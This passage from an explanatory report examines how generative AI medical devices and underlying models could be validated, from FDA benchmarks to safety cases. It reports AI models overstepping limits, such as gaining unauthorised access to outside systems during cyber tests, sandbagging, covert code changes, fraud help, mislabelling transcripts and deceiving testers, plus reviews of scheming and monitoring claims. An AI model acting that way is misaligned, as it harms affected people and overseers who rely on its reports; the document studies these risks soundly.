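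A shared test must stay secret to be very useful. The FDA names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: models may have seen the questions in training, scores may cluster near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real use. Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency asks whether independent bodies could hold test sets that developers never see. Graders would have to be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model.

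Lenz, a specialist in medical device regulation, points out that a company should derive its pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question arguably comes before any discussion of risk or testing. The missing specification also troubled supporters of validating each task, and a list of competencies does not supply it. Testers can measure how often the assistant misses an emergency, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

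### Clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real patients and staff, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

- In a retrospective evaluation, testers run the device on records of real past cases.
- In a shadow deployment, the device processes live cases, but staff do not see its output.
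- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors present scripted complaints.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
- In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow new patients whose care involves the device.

Not every device would need a prospective study, but the cheaper approaches miss some of the failures that matter to the hospital. People in Bean and colleagues' trial left out symptoms and ignored good suggestions. A shadow deployment could not reveal that patients ignore advice, because nobody sees the advice. Tests with actors could reveal the effect of omitted symptoms only if the scripts had the actors forget some, as patients do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be enough.

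Choosing a standard of comparison is also difficult, because many medical questions have several acceptable answers. The FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care. By that standard, an assistant that performs worse than a good doctor could still pass in a town that has no good doctor. For some uses, the FDA would evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team.

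The agency has not settled how many cases are enough. By the rule of three from the first section, if the system made no dangerous errors in 300 consultations with actors, that would show only that its error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it meets the hospital's target of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consultations without a dangerous error.

One response is to keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty beforehand in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours the trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients. Monitoring covers conditions that no earlier study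 could, but it finds a failure only after a patient has encountered it. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

### Competing comments and doubts about legal authority

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, opposed the idea of competency. It wants evaluators to measure performance, reliability, limitations and safety under defined conditions of use, without implying that a system has "human-like or generalized competence".

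The Chamber's alternative is closer to the FDA's approach than its wording suggests. It would test tasks such as gathering information from the patient, forming an assessment, recognising when to escalate and responding to new information, all of which have close counterparts in the FDA's ten elements. The FDA would also choose its tests by intended use. They still disagree, mainly about what a company may conclude from good results. The Chamber has a point here, because calling a system "competent" encourages people to extend a result to untested conditions, as they do when they infer general reasoning ability from a score on science questions.

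The Chamber also worries that small differences in how a company describes a device could lead to very different requirements, causing companies to design around the grid's boundaries instead of the risk. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default, because a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment differs from one that tells a patient to change a dose today. This objection is compatible with the FDA's grid, which already considers the consequences of a wrong answer.

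Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because, they argue, makers are best placed to evaluate them. This shows a limit of the licensing analogy. A doctor who practises badly can lose their licence and livelihood, which encourages care. Software can't be deterred this way, so a licensing system would have to put the pressure on a company.

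The FDA may also lack the power to do this. In the United States, state boards license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The FDA expressly leaves open whether its ideas fit its existing authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Lenz is less worried about the tests before sale, which seem to fit existing processes and largely rename familiar verification and validation steps, but thinks the proposals for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

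The dispute predates the discussion paper. RAPS reported that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. A full licence of the kind Bressman and colleagues discuss would be harder to fit within those powers than the FDA's own proposal, because a licence is not tied to one product's intended use.

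### Why examinations work for people

An examiner who tests a medical student on 300 topics also learns something about the topics left out. This is partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists have known for more than a century. Medical students have also followed similar courses, so a student who can manage kidney failure can almost certainly read a thermometer, and examiners don't need to check.

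AI systems may lack this regularity. A model might answer specialist questions about kidney disease correctly, yet recommend a different dose when the user swaps the order of two sentences. Few human candidates would fail in that way, so no medical board tests for it. Using a medical examination unchanged assumes that an AI system's abilities move together, which is an empirical question. That assumption failed in Bean and colleagues' trial, where licensing-exam scores did not predict how well people did when using the models.

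The FDA's list partly addresses this objection. The agency includes repeated runs, rewordings and trick prompts, which have no equivalent in a doctor's written examination, because software fails in ways that people don't. Testers can also examine software far more thoroughly than they can a person, for example by putting 30,000 dose questions to an assistant in several languages in one afternoon. But they still have to think of the right questions, and a blind spot they miss would affect every hospital that uses the product, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

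Medicine does not rely on broad competence alone, either. A state licence in the United States lets a doctor practise medicine in general, but hospitals decide separately which procedures each doctor may perform. A licensed dermatologist, for example, would still need a hospital's permission to replace a heart valve there. The full analogy supports a broad examination followed by narrower permissions.

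### Predicting results from a profile of abilities

If the abilities of AI systems do not follow the human pattern, evaluators can try to measure their actual pattern directly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate what each test question demands, estimate how much of each demand a model can handle, and use the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on questions it has not faced.

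The ratings come from 18 written rubrics, which a language model applies. The rubrics cover abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and metacognition, which includes knowing what one does not know. Each describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. In an invented example, a dose question from the hospital might rate 1 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning, but 4 for picking out relevant information because the patient's weight is buried in a long note. Two questions on unrelated subjects can have the same ratings, which is how evidence from one is supposed to bear on the other.

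The researchers then plot a model's success against the level of demand on each scale. Success usually falls as demand rises, and an S-shaped curve can describe the fall:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *d*)</sup>)

Here *d* is the demand of the question, *θ* is the model's ability on that scale, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. The researchers define ability as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has an ability of 3.5 in quantitative reasoning and *a* is 2. It would succeed on about 95% of questions at level 2, 73% at level 3 and 27% at level 4. The model's abilities on all the scales form its profile.

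A real question places several demands on a model at once, so a single curve is not enough to predict success. The researchers therefore trained a separate statistical predictor for each AI model, using the full set of ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. The predictor uses a new question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested this method on 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The predictors beat alternatives that used the text of the questions without the ratings, and their advantage was greatest on whole tasks and benchmarks withheld from training. The models are now old, but the method does not depend on them, and the scales extend beyond the hardest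 current questions.

The ratings also show when a test measures something other than what its name suggests. One benchmark of logical reasoning, taken from civil service examinations, also depended heavily on specialised knowledge and metacognition. This is evidence about construct validity, discussed in the first section. It would help a hospital determine whether a test of "clinical judgement" was mostly a test of memory.

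The method also partly addresses the reference-class problem. The parent who asks in Portuguese about paracetamol for a child with kidney disease belongs to several classes with different error rates. Grouping requests by what they demand provides a principled way to choose among these classes and enough similar cases to estimate an error rate. But it works only for weaknesses that the scales capture. If the assistant fails because the question is in Portuguese, and no scale rates the language of a question, the prediction for this parent will be too optimistic.

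An accuracy of 88% is useful for choosing a model but too low for most safety claims. If the hospital's assistant answers 99.9% of dose questions correctly, a predictor that always predicts success will be right 99.9% of the time and never identify a dangerous case. The hospital needs to know which requests make up the remaining 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues predicted success on benchmark questions, many of which the models got wrong, and were not trying to find rare failures in a system that is nearly always right.

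A profile of abilities also describes what a model can do, which may differ from what it does. An assistant might recognise a stroke in every written test and still reassure a frightened patient who insists the symptoms are only tiredness. Testers can find that failure only by applying the same pressure, as the FDA's element on escalation would require.

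## The case for validating the whole model

A hospital that tests its assistant on dose calculations learns nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. The hospital has no reason to check, because no nurse will ask for that help. But the developer sells the same model to thousands of other customers, and some of them will. People who want to validate the whole model start from dangers like this one, which they think come from the model itself and are therefore present in every product built on it.

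One such danger is severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Another is a model's disposition to deceive people or act against their instructions, which could affect any task it performs. Developers can sometimes rule out severe misuse for all uses at once by showing that the model lacks the ability to provide such help, but ruling out a bad disposition is harder.

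### What an inability claim covers

An inability claim is a statement that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing, even when skilled people try hard to make it do so. Researchers call such attempts elicitation, which can include rewording the request, giving the model tools and many tries, removing its refusals, or training it further on the task.

A safety claim about the whole model, if true, covers every use. Suppose testers find the most effective method of getting a model to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and it succeeds in 2% of attempts. The success rate is then at most 2% for anyone who uses the model, whether a hospital patient, a software engineer or a terrorist whom nobody listed as a user.

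A claim of good performance does not extend to other uses in this way, because it requires a lower bound on performance rather than an upper bound. To claim that the assistant calculates doses well in every use, the hospital would have to know the assistant's lowest accuracy in any use. An accuracy of 99.9% on the tested requests does not establish a minimum accuracy on the others.

An inability claim also avoids the objection that safety depends on context, since a model that can't write a persuasive email can't write a persuasive phishing email. Once a model can write both, the objection applies again. The claim covers only harms that require the missing ability. For example, a model that knows nothing about pathogens can still tell a patient with a stroke to lie down instead of seeking emergency care.

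### How the claim weakens

Testers never observe the ceiling *M*. They observe *B*, the best result they managed to get, and someone else may do better. A careful developer therefore adds an allowance *g* for what the testers missed and makes the claim only if

*B* + *g* < *T*

where *T* is the success rate at which the developer would call the model dangerous. Suppose *T* is 20% and the allowance is 10 percentage points (the figures are invented). A model that scores 3% passes easily. If its successor scores 12%, the developer can no longer make the claim, even though nobody has seen the model reach 20%.

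The argument from inability weakens as models become more capable. A weak model fails so badly that the testers' skill hardly matters. As scores approach the threshold, the claim increasingly depends on the size of the allowance for the testers' limited skill, which is the hardest quantity to measure. The developer can no longer claim inability at all for abilities that the strongest models already have.

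Poor elicitation makes *B* too low. In the document-retrieval experiments described earlier, a test without documents would have badly understated how much harmful information an attacker could get from the models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompting and access to tools. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An inability claim therefore has to allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

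A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) imitated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training (fine-tuning) on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability in full. This is encouraging for testers who have such demonstrations, though the ability might be harder to recover in a model that resisted the training.

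Attackers can fine-tune models too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model. Providers have since had years to improve their defences, but anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it without the provider's permission. The experiment also shows that a refusal is poor evidence of inability, because GPT-3.5 Turbo already had the knowledge and had been trained not to share it.

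When a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring. Evidence about a filter applies only to products that use it, so a safety claim about the model becomes a claim about the whole system.

### Dispositions that follow a model

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example from its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access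 and switched off the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such behaviour is rare. However, the reviewer was also a Claude model, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that included one of the four incidents.

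All five cases come from cybersecurity tests, where testers ask models to break into computer systems, so these figures don't give a failure rate for a hospital. But the hospital's assistant might run on a model trained in the same way, and a tendency to complete a task by any available means would matter there too. For instance, an assistant that cannot find a child's weight might make one up.

The best argument for checking a model's disposition is that narrower tests depend on it. A hospital that tests 30,000 dose calculations assumes that the assistant will behave the same way on the ward. If a model deceives its testers, that assumption fails for every task. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in 2026 in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The scenarios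 were artificial, so they do not show how often models do this in real use. But mislabelled transcripts are especially worrying for validation, because developers increasingly use models to grade other models.

A developer can't use a ceiling to rule out a bad disposition, as it can to rule out an ability. Some misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developers did not intend, appears only in certain settings, so a model may behave well under the harshest test and badly elsewhere. The claim that a model will not deceive anyone in any use is therefore closer to a claim of good performance. Developers have tried to get around this by making a claim about ability instead, that even if the model had bad aims, it could not act on them without being caught. Both reviews described below examined such an argument.

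### How companies and the EU divide the risks

The largest developers publish frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what they will do about the results. They test each category of danger separately, but the decision that follows is about the model. This table lists the categories:

| Framework | Version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated AI research; chemical and biological weapons |
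| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | Misuse; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

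Anthropic's entry takes its categories from the company's latest risk report. In December 2026, Anthropic still listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as current. In each of its categories, OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for models that could open new ones.

The lists overlap, but a model could pass under one and fail under another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, even though OpenAI and the EU code each give them their own category. None of these lists covers wrong doses or bad advice about a stroke. "Validating the whole model" therefore means validating it against a short list of catastrophes across all its uses, which is much less than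 showing that every use is safe.

The consequences of a model failing also differ. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The policy now centres on periodic risk reports, some of which outsiders review. The quality of the argument in each report therefore matters more, because the policy relies less on fixed rules.

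The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose effects could reach across society. A company that signs must always assess the four risks in the table. For each risk, it must define tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Before going ahead, it must judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for factors such as later gains in capability and tests that missed some of what the model could do. This margin serves the same purpose as the allowance *g* above, but the code does not set its size.

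Judging each risk takes more than measuring capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service based on the code's third draft, notes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model with middling scores on general tests might still be dangerously willing to help with a cyberattack. The draft counted a model's tendencies, its access to tools and the amount of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. Vanschoren would use both capability tests and safety tests to decide which models face the strictest rules. To save money, he would give the safety tests only to models that pass a capability threshold or that their makers intend for high-risk domains. The scheme is meant for whole models, but the second condition makes it depend partly on intended use.

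### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes one of the most detailed public arguments about the disposition of whole models. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only inside the company. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, the company considers roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would cause, and whether safeguards would stop it. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

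Much of the argument depends on the first of its eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably could not scheme without leaving signs that Anthropic would notice. The lack of such signs is good evidence that the models are not scheming if this claim is true, but means little otherwise. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may be better at acting covertly, or more aware of being tested, than it believes.

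METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

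So METR accepted the conclusion for a different reason, which will hold only while the models' capabilities remain limited. A claim that a model is not yet good enough at scheming has to be made again for each stronger model, whereas a claim that it has good aims could survive an increase in capability. Anthropic's wording has become less confident as its models have improved. In 2025 the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and extended that assessment to future models within a stated scope.

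The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed the report's argument but did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of the conclusions changed.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic have often reached a similar mixed verdict. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a catastrophe. That is evidence from actual uses, which a model-level argument was supposed to make unnecessary, and it is weak evidence about a model that would wait for a better opportunity. METR was harsher about the risk that models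 will automate AI research, finding in May 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

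A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

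Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with methods from safety engineering. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but found that the claim left out much of what a reader would need to check it:

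- **The object.** DeepMind did not specify whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- **The setting.** The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail.
- **The harm.** DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.
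- **The time limit.** The case does not state which observations would make it invalid, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities it says the model lacks, because those abilities also make products more useful.

These gaps matter more for a whole-model claim than for a narrow one. If a hospital forgets to state which version of its assistant it tested, the omission affects one product. A developer makes an inability claim about a whole model in order to cover every product that uses it. If the developer does not define the model, nobody can tell which products the claim covers.

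The reviewers also challenged the first step of the argument by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not unusual stealth. Knight Capital is a weak counter-example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is a better one. The faulty update was an honest mistake, but a saboteur could try to disguise a harmful change as one.

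On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour. Barrett and colleagues doubt that tests of behaviour alone could ever justify such a high-stakes decision. They would also want evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models, as regulators require in aviation and nuclear power.

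The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model now. But the missing definitions are faults in the claim, and a newer model would not fix them.

### Holding back a model

Developers sometimes act on a judgement about a whole model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2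 Astra, in November.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it also withheld uses that might have been safe, such as translating letters. Someone who favours validating each task could reasonably object to that. But OpenAI sells a general product and could not easily have limited customers to translation. A tendency to deceive would also have made it harder for any customer to trust its own tests of the model. Few details of the results are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem appeared in every kind of use or only when the model worked as an agent.

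Anthropic went further in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

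Holding back a release protects customers and the public from misuse, but it does less to prevent harm from a model's disposition, because the developer may still use the model internally. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use.

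## The case for layers of evidence

People who favour layers of evidence think that a hospital's tests of its own uses and a developer's tests of the whole model measure different things, so both are necessary. The developer would test the model once for everyone who builds on it, and each hospital, bank or carmaker would add a smaller body of evidence about its own use.

Cullen O'Keefe defended a simple version of this view in his reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. He thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that some safety interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful, because finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought.

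O'Keefe was writing about interventions, but each intervention has to be tested at the level where it is applied. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, someone has to test the model, and if a company relies on an email scanner to stop phishing, someone has to test the scanner. Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse those image requests, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The harder problem is how evidence about a model can support a claim about a product, and safety engineers have worked on similar problems for decades.

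### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on general models "upstream" and work on particular applications "downstream". Downstream engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They trace its possible causes, down to a sticking valve, and design the system so that no single fault can produce the hazard. The right controls depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses, because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

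Upstream researchers start from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and test for it outside any application. Their results can look alarming to a downstream engineer. A safety-critical system might have a target of at most one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas in the model evaluations that McDermid and colleagues had seen, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They add that nobody can tell how far this is from an acceptable risk without knowing the context of use.

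McDermid and colleagues want upstream researchers to tell downstream engineers how models tend to fail, though they describe this link between the two kinds of work as speculative for now. Engineers already search for hazards with a method called HAZOP, in which they apply prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than" to a system and ask whether each deviation could occur. They could add the typical failures of general models to these prompts. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. A team taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would then ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how soon the car detects them. A British hospital might ask whether the model confuses British and American drug names.

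The link also requires a downstream team, and when someone uses a general model directly, no engineer has analysed that use. McDermid and colleagues would leave such uses to national AI regulators, who would also watch for failures that cross domains, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. A maritime authority would still judge an AI system that plans voyages, but it lacks the legal power and the staff to assess risks beyond shipping.

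### The BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, put both kinds of evidence into a single safety case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They call it a whole-system approach, but by this they mean one application with its equipment, staff and surroundings, not everything that anyone might do with a general product. The case has four linked parts:

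- The ethics argument weighs safety against values such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, and justifies the trade-offs to the people they affect.
- The system argument covers hazards in the wider system and the controls on them, such as backups, monitoring and human oversight.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model that developers trained and tested for one job, including their choice of data.
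- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming.

The boundaries between these parts affect who has to provide the evidence. McDermid and colleagues, for example, place document retrieval in the purpose-specific argument, even when the underlying model is general, because companies add retrieval to make a model more accurate for a particular purpose. The hospital would therefore have to justify its guideline library itself rather than rely on the developer's evidence.

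The parts also have to inform one another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One hazard clinicians identify is that the system might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers then penalise the model for such recommendations during training. Anyone who later changes the penalty needs to be able to trace which clinical claim depends on it.

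A well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after their own accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopted them largely because they seem sensible. A safety case can also become a mere paperwork exercise, as a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

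### Components without a known use

Layered evidence requires someone to test a part before knowing where others will use it. The car industry has a procedure for this in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

Suppose a supplier makes a chip that controls brakes, without knowing which cars will contain it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, including what the chip must do, how dangerous its failure would be and what protection the rest of the car provides. It designs and tests the chip against those assumptions, then gives the carmaker both the assumptions and the evidence. The carmaker has to show that each assumption holds in its vehicle. If the supplier assumed that another circuit would cut the power within 10 milliseconds of a fault,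 and the carmaker's circuit takes 50, the supplier's evidence does not support the claim that the brakes are safe in that car. Either company can then change its design, or they can gather new evidence.

McDermid and colleagues compare this procedure to evaluations of general AI models, but have found it difficult even for simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might install one at each wheel, install one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. Analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general model has far more possible arrangements than a motor, so its developer would have to make narrow assumptions to keep the work manageable, and fewer customers could then rely on the evidence.

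### Master files for foundation models

Medical regulation has a similar way of sharing evidence about components. As the FDA's *Device Master Files* explains, a device maker often needs another company's part or process, such as a sterilisation method, which the FDA has to review. The supplier may not want the device maker to see its trade secrets, so it can send the details to the FDA in a confidential master file and give each client a letter that allows the agency to consult the file. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc, speaking to the trade publication MedTech Dive, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug in that capsule.

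The FDA's discussion paper asks whether developers of foundation models should be able to file in the same way. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file could contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails;
- results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients;
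- its guardrails;
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, with its own configuration, users and setting, because a model's failure rate in the developer's tests does not measure what happens when a particular nurse relies on a particular screen. ISO 26262 divides responsibility in the same way. Master files are looser, however, because the FDA sets no specific content requirements for existing files. Two developers could therefore file very different evidence, and neither would have to state its assumptions as a chip supplier does.

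Developers also have little reason to file. In its paper, the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics quotes it, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A company that sells one model to every industry may earn little from device makers, and to file it would have to describe the model's failures to a regulator. The existing rules also suit a fairly stable product. A supplier should notify clients before it changes anything, and it cannot withdraw its permission once the FDA has used the file and approved a client's application. An alloy maker can accept those terms more easily than a company that replaces its model every few months. A developer might still file to attract device makers, and confidentiality removes one objection.

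If developers don't file, device makers will have to get what they need by contract. Hall Render advises them to review their contracts for terms on model versions, audit rights and notice of updates. A large device maker may be able to negotiate these terms, but a start-up that buys access at the standard price probably can't.

### The hospital's assistant in layers

The hospital from the earlier sections could divide its evidence between the developer and itself as follows (the details and rates are invented):

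| Job | Developer's base claim | Assumption about use | Hospital's added test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses for nurses | Given a weight and a dosing rule, the model is off by more than a tenth in fewer than 1 in 50,000 calculations. | The request gives the weight in kilograms and includes the right rule. | Nurses enter prescriptions on a busy simulated ward, and pharmacists check the entries and the doses. |
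| Summaries for doctors | When someone asks for a fact that is in a record, the model fails to find it in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases. | The record is typed, in English and under 50 pages long. | Doctors compare summaries with the full records and look for missing allergies, medicines and diagnoses. |
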